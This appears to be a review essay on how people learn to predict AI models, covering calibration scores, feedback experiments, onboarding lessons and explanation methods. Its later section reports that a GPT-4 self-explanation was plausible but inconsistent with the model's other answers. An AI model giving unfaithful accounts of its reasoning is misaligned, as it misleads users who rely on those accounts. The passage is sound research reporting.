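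Suppose this person has 100 questions of each kind. They give the first model only the arithmetic and get 100 right answers. They give the second model everything and get 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The second model's accuracy in use is 67%, compared with 100% for the first. But the second model is the worse choice only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, because then the 100 extra right answers don't make up for the 100 wrong ones.

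To compare real models, the researchers score how well people's expectations match a model's performance:

**Score for one question** = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's estimate of the model's chance of being right, and α is the weight on wrong answers. They add up the scores and divide by the highest possible total, so the result lies between 0 and 1. Each α corresponds to a person who uses the model only when b is at least α / (1 + α). This threshold is 50% when α = 1 and 99% when α = 99, which suits someone for whom mistakes do serious harm.

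| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models tested when mistakes carried a small penalty, and it still led at the 90% threshold. At 99% it scored lowest, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored highest. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

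The evidence for that is thin. At the 99% threshold, all eight scores are within 0.013 of each other, and they come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, with BERT's estimates used in place of people's beliefs. The score also doesn't reflect how often a model is wrong. Because it weights wrong answers so heavily, it is close to people's average doubt about the questions the model fails. For both GPT-4 and Alpaca, people would have put the chance of a right answer on those questions at a little over 60%. If, to use invented error rates, Alpaca gets 60 questions in 100 wrong and GPT-4 gets 20 wrong, someone who accepts answers as often as they expect them to be right will accept about 37 wrong answers from Alpaca and 12 from GPT-4. A safer conclusion is that people were no better at predicting GPT-4's mistakes than those of much weaker models.

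GPT-4 was the strongest of the eight models compared, but all eight date from 2023 or earlier, so the score would have to be recalculated for models from 2025 and 2026. People's expectations may also have changed since then.

In an interview with Zaino (2025), *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms*, Raux suggests that a model's training could take into account what people infer from each mistake, because some mistakes damage trust more than others. But removing only the mistakes that look silly to people might make a model seem more reliable than it is. People would predict the model better only if the remaining mistakes occurred where they expected them.

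### Finding out what was right

Fifty pictures with feedback were enough to improve people's predictions considerably in the 2018 experiment with Vicki. Outside experiments, people often don't find out whether an answer was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when they don't in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. The model argued for the right answer every time with some participants and for the wrong answer every time with others.

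An adviser that is always wrong should be the easiest to learn about. If there are only two possible answers, it is also as useful as one that is always right, because a person can choose the other answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the adviser that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers conclude that the adviser's record made no difference.

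The questions were hard enough that people could rarely tell on their own when the adviser was wrong. In an earlier check, 90 students got 47% of them right, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Similarly, a patient who asks a chatbot about a mole can rarely tell whether its answer is wrong.

Accurate feedback doesn't always correct a mistaken assumption, though. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics problem to a person or to an AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Half the problems were easy for people and half were hard. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each kind, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard ones.

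At the end, 34% of participants chose the AI for both kinds of problem when it had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". The share who chose the best policy was 55% with the humanlike AI and 73% with the black box. The researchers argue that people who saw the AI as humanlike inferred from its success on hard problems that it must also be good at easy ones.

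Chance probably explains part of the overuse. Someone who split the 30 easy problems evenly between the AI and people would see the AI do at least as well as the people about 30% of the time, because 15 results from each are too few to reveal a 12-point difference reliably. But that applies to both presentations, so it doesn't explain why the humanlike presentation led to more overuse.

### Six weeks with a display on the door

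People can also use a system for weeks and revise only the details of their mental model. *How it Works*, by Tullio, Dey and colleagues, describes a 2007 field study in a university's human resources department. Screens outside four managers' offices used a colour scale from green to red to show how interruptible each manager was. Statistical models estimated this from data including keyboard and mouse activity and the sound of talking. Over six weeks, the researchers repeatedly interviewed eight of the managers' staff about how they thought the system worked.

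At first, the staff listed many things the system might be sensing. They gradually dropped most of them, and a larger share of what remained was correct. But they named about two correct inputs on average at both the beginning and the end, so they had mostly discarded wrong ideas without picking up new right ones. Some discarded ideas for poor reasons. One participant correctly ruled out cameras, but on the grounds that they were "too Big Brother". Another wrongly ruled out sound because the display hadn't changed after she talked in her manager's office.

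Their ideas of how the system turned these inputs into a colour hardly changed. Two people thought it followed a short list of rules, and three thought it compared current activity with an average, which was closest to the truth. One believed throughout that the manager set the colour by hand. When the screen was red although the manager was free, this participant suggested that she had finished what she was doing but "hadn't hit the key", a kind of explanation that could reconcile any colour with the belief.

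Half of the staff had screens that also listed the inputs behind the current estimate, such as "talking detected". The list made no significant difference to how many correct inputs they named, and they had usually forgotten any newly learned inputs by the following week. The participant who believed the manager set the colour manually took the list as the manager's justification for that choice.

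The study is small, and it asked people to explain the system rather than predict it. The person who believed in manual control may have been as good as anyone at guessing when the screen would be red. The staff also had little good feedback to learn from. The system could not detect whether a manager was in the office, so it sometimes showed an empty office as interruptible, and the staff had to judge for themselves whether the manager was free.

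A recent display was more successful. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) gave 246 people a chatbot running on Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024. Some also saw a chart of six traits, such as toxicity and a tendency to flatter, calculated from the model's internal activations. Those who saw a chart were moderately better at anticipating and judging the chatbot's behaviour than those who did not, and a chart that changed during the conversation helped more than a fixed one. Unlike the list of inputs on the office doors, this chart showed the traits that people had to judge.

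### Knowing enough French to notice a mistake

A person who can't recognise an error learns less from practice, even with a score after every attempt. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, with 45 people who knew varying amounts of French. Each participant had 16 short French recordings, which the speech model Whisper had translated into English sentence by sentence. They could replace any sentences they distrusted with a professional translation. A language model, Mistral-7B, then answered a question using only the resulting translation.

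A correct answer earned 12 points, minus a deduction for each sentence replaced. In a four-sentence passage, replacing one sentence left 9 points, replacing two left 6, and replacing all four left none. A wrong answer lost 6 points. Eleven of the 16 translations contained an error that led to a wrong answer, and the other five were good enough. Someone who never replaced anything would have scored 5 × 12 − 11 × 6 = −6, and someone who replaced everything would have scored 0. The average score was 45. A perfect player would have scored 159 if every passage had four sentences and one replacement was always enough.

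People with intermediate or fluent French scored higher per question as they practiced. The intermediate group improved fastest, perhaps because the fluent group did well from the start. Beginners fell further behind the best possible score as they went on, because they replaced more and more sentences to avoid the penalty.

The way the researchers grouped people makes this result look a little stronger than it is. They started from people's ratings of their own French, then moved some people up or down according to how well they had judged the quality of other translations during the session. People who were good at spotting bad translations were therefore more likely to count as fluent. The comparison shows that people who can judge translations learn more about the translator, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of knowing French.

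People most readily learned to react to incomplete or unnatural English and to words that sound alike. They were already fairly good with names and rare words. They had the most trouble using the topic, although it was a useful clue because most of the faulty translations were about sport and most of the good ones were about science. "Be careful with sport" is as simple as any rule in Marvin's game, but a simple pattern helps only if people consider the feature it depends on, and participants apparently didn't think of sorting the passages by topic.

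Fifteen people had no extra help, 15 saw Whisper's transcript of the audio, and 15 saw highlights on parts of the translation that a separate program had marked as likely errors (error spans).

| Extra help | Beginners' score | Intermediate | Fluent | All | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6 | 30.0 | 71.0 | 46.9 | 64.6% |
| Transcription | 34.0 | 56.7 | 54.2 | 49.8 | 68.0% |
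| Error spans | 41.8 | 34.1 | 43.0 | 38.5 | 70.0% |

Highlighted error spans led to the most correct answers but the lowest scores. People tended to replace whatever was highlighted, including sentences that were good enough. Accuracy alone is misleading in this game because anyone can reach 100% by replacing everything. The highlights were also better than a real user could expect, because the program that produced them had access to a correct English version of each recording.

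Han and colleagues conclude that transcriptions help people build better mental models. The clear benefit was in the intermediate group, where the six people with transcriptions scored significantly higher than the five without (56.7 versus 30.0). Fluent speakers scored lower with transcriptions, possibly because they read instead of listening. The groups had only four to seven people each, too few to settle the question. Participants given transcriptions could also see them throughout, so the higher scores may come from spotting errors in the sentence at hand rather than from knowing Whisper better. Testing these participants afterwards without transcriptions would distinguish between the two explanations.

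### The answers people happen to see

Even a careful learner with good feedback can get the wrong idea from an unusual set of examples. In Dreyfuss and Raux's field experiment, about 900 current and expectant parents saw real conversations in which a parenting chatbot had misunderstood the question and given a useless answer. One group saw misunderstandings that a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when asked which brand to buy. The other group saw stranger ones, such as recommending baby food. Afterwards, 49% of the first group and 39% of the second chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, but the parents had seen only failures.

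People's own choices can also limit what they see. In the experiment with 60 decisions, participants saw results only for the option they picked, so a person who stopped giving the AI easy problems stopped learning how well it did on them. Similarly, someone who gives up on a chatbot after one silly mistake never sees the later answers that might have changed their mind.

A random sample of cases avoids this problem, but it becomes less instructive as models improve. Out of 50 random photographs from the clinic, about 10 will be blurred, and the classifier will get about 4 of those wrong, along with 1 of the 40 sharp ones. An attentive dermatologist could notice that it does worse on blurred photographs. If the classifier were wrong on only one photograph in 100, she would probably see no errors. She would learn more from a set with extra blurred photographs, including some the classifier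 got right and some it got wrong, provided that somebody tells her how common blurred photographs are in the clinic.

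## Teaching people the failure patterns before they use the model

Once the dermatologist in the invented clinic has learned that the classifier does badly on blurred photographs, she can tell a new colleague, so he doesn't have to review hundreds of photographs to discover it himself. Researchers call this kind of lesson, given before people start using a model, onboarding. Her colleague still has to recognise which photographs the rule covers and act on it with a patient waiting. People in experiments have had trouble with both.

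### Rules in people's own words

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, had people write the rules themselves. Their simple theory of learning is that a person applies an example's lesson to every case that is similar enough and follows old habits on everything else. The example's "radius" is how similar a case has to be for the lesson to apply. Someone who sees an AI wrongly answer a question about a singer might become wary of its answers about singers, all musicians or people in general.

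An algorithm picks the examples to teach one at a time. It always adds the example and radius that would prevent the most wrong decisions. The researchers prove that this can't do too badly:

**L(chosen set)** ≤ (1 − 1/e) × L(best set) + (1/e) × L(no lesson)

Here L is the number of wrong decisions and e is about 2.718. If people would make 20 wrong decisions without a lesson and 5 after the best possible one, they would make at most 0.63 × 5 + 0.37 × 20, or about 10.5, after the lesson the algorithm chooses. The proof assumes that learners generalise exactly as far as the algorithm intends, but real people may not.

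To find out, the researchers gave crowd workers questions about short Wikipedia passages, along with a simulated AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. In each of nine lessons, participants answered a question or let the AI answer it. They then saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and whether they should have relied on the AI. Two contrasting examples and ten typical words showed them what the topic covered. They also wrote down a rule, and the correct one was always that the AI was good or bad at a certain topic.

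Of the 50 participants, 25 wrote accurate rules. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, such as "AI is good at people" when the topic was musicians. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant. With differently chosen examples and no contrasting pairs or typical words, only 14 of 50 people wrote accurate rules.

Participants then took a 15-question test with their own rules on the screen and the AI's answers hidden. Scores out of 100 measured how well the words of each final answer matched the correct one. Participants with accurate rules scored 62.8, and the others scored 53.5. Learning the right rules may not explain this gap, because careful readers probably write better rules and also answer more questions correctly. In support of this explanation, the gap was larger on questions participants answered themselves (73.9 against 60.6) than on questions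 they left to the AI (53.4 against 50.0). The scores on questions left to the AI were not far above the 46.7 that the AI scored on the whole test. Anyone who followed accurate rules should have scored close to 100 on those questions, so participants with accurate rules often ignored them, even though they had written the rules themselves and could still see them.

The taught group scored 58.2 overall and an untaught group scored 57.6. The untaught group could see the AI's answers before deciding, so the comparison may understate the lesson's benefit.

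### A lesson step by step

In their 2023 study, Mozannar and colleagues no longer relied on participants to find the right words. IntegrAI searched for the regions and a language model described them. The lesson went like this:

1. **Practice.** The person tries a few cases without the AI.
2. **Fact card.** A card lists what the AI takes in and puts out, what data it learned from, and how accurate it and people are, both overall and on certain kinds of case.
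3. **Attempt.** The person gets a case from one of the regions, sees the AI's answer, and either uses it or gives their own.
4. **Feedback.** The person finds out whether they were right and whether the AI was.
5. **The wider region.** The person learns that the case belongs to a larger group. They see its description, advice to use or ignore the AI there, how accurate the AI and people are on it, and a gallery of further examples.
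6. **Second pass.** After steps 3 to 5 for every region, the person repeats the lessons in which they answered wrongly.

The researchers tried this on two tasks. In one, people had to say whether a blurred picture taken from a car contained a traffic light. Faster R-CNN, an object detector from 2015, helped them by drawing a box around any light it found and giving a confidence score. In the other, people answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU with help from GPT-3.5-turbo, which added a one-sentence explanation. The lesson covered ten regions for the pictures and seven for the questions.

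The card for the traffic light task listed the detector's accuracy as 90% on pictures with more than five traffic lights, 62% on those with one to four, and 86% on those with none. People couldn't tell which figure applied to a picture without already knowing whether it contained a light, but with some thought they could work out that the detector missed lights more often than it reported lights that weren't there. About half the pictures contained a light and the card listed overall accuracy as 78%, so a "yes" from the detector should be right about 83% of the time and a "no" about 74%.

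Everyone saw the card, including the people who got no lesson, so the experiment tests what steps 3 to 6 add to a page of basic facts.

### Better on road pictures, no change on exam questions

When a case in the test fell into one of the regions, some people also saw the region's description and a recommendation to use or ignore the AI.

| | Road pictures | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
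| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lesson | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Lesson | 82.6% (p = 0.042) | 74.4% (p = 0.792) |
| Lesson and recommendations | 79.9% (p = 0.268) | 73.7% (p = 0.747) |
| Recommendations, no lesson | 81.4% (p = 0.206) | 69.8% (p = 0.101) |
| Lesson using another method's regions | 80.4% (p = 0.261) | not tested |

The p-values compare each condition with people who used the AI without a lesson, and are corrected for multiple comparisons. On the road pictures, people who had the lesson were right 5.4 percentage points more often, and did better than either people or the AI alone. They were also faster, at 5.9 seconds per picture compared with 7.8.

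It is less clear that the failure patterns caused the improvement. The lesson in the table's last row used regions from DOMINO, an older discovery method, and its improvement was not statistically significant. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that their own lesson did more than familiarise people with the task, possibly because of what IntegrAI had found. But they compared each lesson only with no lesson, not with the other lesson. The two lessons' results are 2.2 points apart, with standard errors of 1.3 and 1.4, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The DOMINO lesson also left out step 5, so even a real difference wouldn't show whether people had benefited from better regions or from having any description at all.

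The vagueness of the descriptions is another reason for doubt. One region of road pictures consisted of "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions", which fits almost any picture taken from a car. Several of the other nine are nearly as vague, and they overlap. It's hard to imagine anyone using them to decide when to believe the detector. People may have gained more from ten attempts with feedback, or from learning that the detector's answers were worth using, than from the descriptions. They chose its answer on 25.5% of pictures after the lesson and 16.5% without it. After the DOMINO lesson, the figure was 24.4%.

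The exam descriptions were much clearer, since most of them named a subject such as marketing or sociology, but teaching them to people made no difference to accuracy. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5-turbo's explanations often expressed uncertainty, so people already had a warning. They also mention the 20-point gap between the model and people working alone, which matters because someone who can't answer a question gains little from knowing that the model can't either.

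Recommendations without a lesson may have made people do worse on the exam questions. Their accuracy was 5.2 points lower, though this could be due to chance, and they took six seconds longer per question.

### Asking whether people know when the model will fail

Stringham and colleagues suspected that the lesson on exam questions had worked, but that measuring team accuracy had missed the effect. They reused the questions and descriptions from the 2023 study and changed the test. For each of 20 questions, participants said whether they would use the AI, would not use it or were uncertain, and gave a reason, but they didn't have to answer the question itself. They did this before the lesson and again, with the same questions, after it.

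Of the 20 participants, 18 scored higher the second time (p = 0.0009). The average improvement was 0.88 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which is conventionally a large effect. People without graduate-level training in computer science improved by 20 percentage points and the others by 11. Even after the lesson, some participants scored as low as 25%.

The effect varied enormously by subject:

| Subject of the question | Before the lesson | After |
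|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Sociology | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| High school computer science | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Anatomy | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| High school statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| No matching description | 0.00 | 0.63 |

The study had no untaught group, so some of the improvement could come from seeing the questions a second time. Most participants were doctoral students in language technology or their friends, recruited through the researchers' network, and they may have wanted the lesson to work. But it is hard to see how either repetition or motivation would produce these particular changes.

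Scores rose on nine subjects, and the descriptions mentioned all of them except business ethics. They fell on four subjects that the descriptions did not mention. The lesson changed what people expected of the model.

It is less clear whether their expectations became more accurate. The last row of the table covers questions that the researchers added because no description fitted them. People were supposed to recognise this and choose "uncertain", which nobody could have known to do before the lesson. If five of each person's 20 questions were like this, as the set-up suggests, they alone would add 5/20 × 63, or about 16 points, to the average score. That is a large part of the reported improvement, and it reflects knowing what the lesson covered more than knowing where GPT-3.5-turbo fails. The researchers also asked people whether they would use the AI, which isn't quite the same as asking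 whether it will be right. A sociologist might decline its help on a sociology question that she expects it to get right.

### Patterns applied where they don't fit

On moral scenarios, which ask whether the behaviour in a short story is wrong, the figure fell from 0.64 to 0.12. GPT-3.5-turbo often failed these questions, but participants expected it to fail only 3 times after the lesson, down from 16 before. No description mentioned moral scenarios, but one said the model did well on questions related to sociology. Stringham and colleagues think people took moral scenarios to be close enough to sociology for that description to apply.

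Something similar happened in the other direction with machine learning. The lesson warned that the model was bad at mathematical questions with calculations, and participants apparently applied this warning to machine learning questions that the model could answer. Statistics scores fell too, and the researchers give the same explanation. That explanation is more debatable for statistics, because MMLU classes high school statistics as mathematics and GPT-3.5-turbo was error-prone in all of MMLU's mathematics subjects. Participants who expected it to fail were arguably using the pattern correctly.

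A verbal description of a model's strengths or weaknesses has no exact boundary, so people have to guess how far it applies. If the clinic's new colleague is told that the classifier is unreliable on blurred photographs, he might start to distrust dark photographs too and waste time checking correct diagnoses. Applying reassurance too broadly is more dangerous. If he hears that the classifier is good on sharp photographs, he may assume that this includes sharp photographs of rare conditions and stop checking diagnoses that he should check.

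A lesson could guard against this by including near misses, cases that seem to fit a pattern but don't. For the exam questions, the lesson on sociology could be followed by a moral scenario. The 2021 lessons used contrasting examples for this purpose, but half the participants still wrote inaccurate rules, so near misses may reduce the problem without solving it.

Giving people only a general warning would keep them from misapplying patterns, but it may not help much. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of specific pieces of AI misinformation on their reasoning.

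### A warning beside the case

Alternatively, a program can decide which cases fit a pattern and show the warning only on those. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this with 225 crowd workers on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. Each person labelled 30 cases alone, with a simulated AI, or with the AI and short descriptions of its behaviour.

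The model was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only 3 of 10 cases from two difficult groups. For the reviews, these groups were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. For the birds, they were two kinds of wren and two kinds of woodpecker. The descriptions appeared beside these ten cases and included, for instance, the model's 20% accuracy on that type.

People who had the AI with descriptions were significantly more accurate on the reviews and the birds than people without AI, but not significantly more accurate than people who had the AI without descriptions. On the satellite images, where people were right about 90% of the time on their own, neither kind of help significantly changed overall accuracy.

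The warnings worked as intended on the woodpeckers. People could tell the two species apart without help, did worse when they saw the AI's wrong answers, and recovered when they also had a description of the confusion. The warnings didn't improve accuracy on the flagged reviews. The researchers think participants didn't know how to act on the warning because they couldn't spot a fake review themselves. But there were only two possible answers, so reversing the AI's answer on all ten flagged reviews would have got seven of them right. Apparently people don't readily treat a model that is usually wrong as a source of information, even when they know its accuracy.

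More consistently, people relied more on the AI when there was *no* warning. That was sensible here, because the flagged groups contained seven of the AI's eight errors, an error coverage of 88%. Real failure patterns can cover far fewer errors, as the one for GPT-4o on school mathematics did. Someone who assumed the AI was safe to rely on whenever there was no warning would then miss most of its mistakes.

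Participants who had descriptions also became more accurate on reviews and birds over the 30 cases, which may mean they were learning when to overrule the AI. They rated their trust in the AI and its helpfulness no differently from people without descriptions. Nobody tested them after removing the descriptions, so it isn't clear how much they had learned and how much they were reading off the screen.

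*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI systems answering questions together, recommends showing people, as they work, where the AI has succeeded and failed so far in each subject, instead of giving them only a summary beforehand. This would keep the information up to date, but only if someone finds out which answers were right.

### What a stronger trial would need

The main gap in these studies is the lack of a fair comparison between a lesson that teaches failure patterns and an equally long lesson that doesn't. People in both lessons should attempt the same examples and get the same feedback, but only one group should hear what the examples have in common. A third group could learn false patterns, to test whether the content of the patterns matters. Researchers would have to assign people to the groups at random and compare the groups directly.

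Such a trial would need about 290 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 2.2 points between two lessons, judging by the spread of scores in the road picture experiment. Mozannar and colleagues had 50 per group, which is enough to have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 5.4 points.

The test should use new cases, including some just outside the patterns, and score people's predictions against what the model did. Asking the same people to make decisions with the model would then show whether those who predict it better also make better decisions with its help. A second test some weeks later would show whether they remember the lesson.

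Finding suitable participants may be difficult. Stringham and colleagues first tried crowd workers, but some gave nonsensical reasons and others assumed they could look things up. After rewriting the instructions, the researchers trusted only two of six people to have understood the task, so they turned to people they knew.

The trial should also use a current model. The newest model in any of these lessons was GPT-3.5-turbo, and a warning about its elementary mathematics would mislead people about 2026 models. Lessons about what a failure looks like may stay accurate longer than lessons about which subjects to avoid. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, sorted the failures in 100,000 chatbot conversations into eight types, then replaced the original answers, from around 2024, with answers from three recent leading models. The newer models failed much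 less often, but the mix of failure types stayed about the same. Teaching people to recognize failures would also fill a need, because in 79% of the original failures the user gave no sign of noticing that anything was wrong.

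## Whether explanations help people predict the model

An explanation accompanies a single answer and should show why the model gave it, whereas a lesson about failure patterns describes how the model behaves in general. Suppose the classifier in the invented clinic labels a mole "suspicious" and highlights its ragged edge. The dermatologist may conclude that the classifier will also label other moles with ragged edges "suspicious". If the edge did determine the answer, she can now predict the classifier's labels a little better.

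Researchers have mostly tested three kinds of explanation:

- Highlights mark the parts of the input that influenced the answer most. A common method, LIME, makes many altered copies of the input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula that gives each feature a weight.
- Similar past cases come from the training data. A program picks the ones whose internal representation in the model is closest to that of the new case.
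- A self-explanation is a language model's own account of its answer. The model can write it before answering, as step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought), or afterwards, as a justification.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) separates three qualities of explanations. An explanation is faithful if it matches how the model reached the answer, plausible if it makes sense to people, and useful if it helps them do what they set out to do. An explanation that is plausible but not faithful is dangerous because people will believe it and then predict the model's behavior incorrectly. Even faithful highlighting of words in the input can leave out what matters. In one of Sun's examples, a model checks a claim about someone named Rodney against evidence. Highlighting "Rodney" doesn't show that the model relied on the match between the names in the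 claim and the evidence.

### Predicting new cases and altered ones

In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's answer to a new input. The dermatologist might study 16 photographs with the classifier's answers and highlights, then predict its answers to 16 new photographs without highlights.

In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input with the model's answer and explanation, then predicts the model's answer to an altered version of that input. For example, a classifier might label a photo of a mole "suspicious" and highlight a hair lying across it. The highlight gives the person a reason to predict that the label would change if the hair were edited out. This is usually an easier test for an explanation to pass than one that requires the person to work out a general rule, because the person can look at the explanation while predicting.

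Hase and Bansal's experiment, which included both tests, is the main early comparison with proper controls. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One small neural network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and was right 81% of the time. Another used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year and was right 83% of the time.

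Besides LIME, Hase and Bansal tested four kinds of explanation: a rule that nearly guarantees the model's answer (Anchor), a similar typical case (a prototype), a series of edits that flips the answer (a decision boundary), and a combination of these three with LIME. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's answers and predicted its answers to new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the answers to the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's answers to altered inputs twice, the second time with explanations of its answers to the original inputs.

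The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, once students had explanations. The first two columns group the 2,166 responses by task, and the last two group them by test.

| Explanation | Census records | Film reviews | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | **+11.3** | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
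| Decision boundary | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Combination | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two figures in bold are statistically significant (p = 0.014 and p = 0.032). Even these could be due to chance, since about one comparison in 20 would pass the usual threshold if no explanation had any effect. Students also saw everything twice, and no group had a second look without explanations, so practice may account for part of any gain. But the margins of error run from 8 to 13 points either way, so several methods could have a worthwhile effect that the experiment was too small to detect. The lack of a clear effect fits with the earlier finding that attention maps did not help people predict Vicki, but neither result rules out a modest benefit.

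Some students struggled to remember what they had learned from the examples by the time they had to predict. That may be why prototypes did better in the counterfactual test, where the explanation was on the screen. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes a later experiment that mixed training and testing to avoid this problem.

Two of the film reviews show that a helpful explanation has to contain information about whether a change in wording will change the model's answer. The model had rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and students had to predict its answer to "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". LIME gave large positive weights to "funny" and "moment", which were in both versions, so the answer was likely to stay positive, and it did. With LIME or a prototype, five of six responses were right, up from three of six.

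The other review called a film "bittersweet", and the altered version replaced that word with "teary" and changed two more words. The model's answer switched to negative, but only 7 of 13 responses with explanations predicted this. LIME gave the changed words tiny weights. Anchor's rule was that sentences with "bittersweet" are positive, which didn't help once the word was removed, because a rule about what is enough to produce an answer doesn't tell a person what would change it.

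Students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an answer. Higher ratings did not reliably go with better predictions. For example, the combination was among the best rated but had no clear effect on accuracy.

### Heartbeats that look alike

In a study of 11 physicians and 3 final-year medical students, *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) compared explanations that use highlights with explanations that show similar cases. The model was a neural network that sorted recordings of single heartbeats into normal ones and three abnormal types. It was right 98.3% of the time overall, but only about 70% on the two rarest types.

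Each participant saw 12 heartbeats per display, 4 of which the network had got wrong. One display gave the network's confidence and highlighted the parts of the trace that LIME picked out. Another showed the 50 most similar heartbeats from the training data with their labels. A third added an editor that let participants stretch or flatten the trace and watch the output change.

| How often participants agreed with the network | Highlights | Similar cases | Similar cases and editor |
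|---|---|---|---|
| When it was right | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| When it was wrong | 73% | 48% | 50% |

With highlights, participants agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. Seven of the 14 first leaned towards the correct type, then persuaded themselves it was wrong. One began with "I don't think this is normal", saw that the network had labelled the heartbeat normal, found a small spike and a normal slope to justify the label, and accepted it. Others couldn't tell which feature of a highlighted stretch mattered, such as its height or width.

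Participants could use similar cases to check the model's answer. For one heartbeat, most of the similar cases were normal, but they had a small bump called a P-wave that the heartbeat lacked. A physician noticed this and correctly rejected the network's answer. In the experiment on photographs of meals, similar cases also protected people better against the AI's errors.

Judging by the published spread, the 25-point difference on wrong answers is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the displays also differed in other ways. The similar cases came with a count of how many neighbours had each label, which shows doubt more vividly than a single confidence score. Participants who didn't agree with a wrong answer often just wanted more information about the patient. They also never had to predict the network's answer to a new heartbeat. The study is therefore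 evidence that similar cases help experts judge individual answers, but only indirect evidence that they improve experts' mental models of the network.

The editor let participants run their own counterfactual simulations. One suspected that the network had classified a heartbeat as abnormal because it was narrow, and predicted that stretching it would shift the output towards normal. It did, and the participant became more confident in the network's classification. The successful prediction was evidence that the participant understood the network, but the network could still have been wrong about the heartbeat. Some other edits that should have made a heartbeat look abnormal instead pushed the output towards normal, probably because the training data contained so few abnormal examples. Participants didn't think of that possibility until the researchers explained it after the study.

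### When a language model gives its reasons

Models' explanations of their own answers seem well suited to helping people predict other answers, because they can state a general rule. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a person will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models' answers match such expectations.

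One of GPT-4's explanations was sensible but misleading about how the model would answer a related question. GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, explaining that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. But when asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there, it answered no.

Chen and colleagues measured how often this happens with a score called simulation precision:

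**Precision** = follow-up questions on which the model's answer matches what people infer ÷ all follow-up questions to which the explanation implies an answer

On yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, compared with 50% for guessing. Having the model write its explanation before the answer rather than after it made no clear difference.

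These figures don't measure how much the explanations helped, because nobody made predictions without them. A person who knows the right answers would often predict GPT-4's answers correctly anyway. As a check, the researchers had the models justify the answer they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. This shows that the score can detect a very bad explanation, but not that a normal explanation helps much more than the answer alone.

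People also rated how coherent and factually correct the explanations were. These ratings correlated with precision at only about 0.01 to 0.02, while different people's ratings correlated with each other at almost 0.4. Convincing explanations therefore helped people predict the model no better than unconvincing ones. Chen and colleagues point out that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make the models more predictable.

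### More confidence, hardly more accuracy

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) adds the missing comparison between predictions made with and without explanations. In the human part of the study, 28 student volunteers, most of them frequent users of language models, predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. In the first round they saw a starter question and GPT-4's answer. In the second they also saw GPT-4's explanation.

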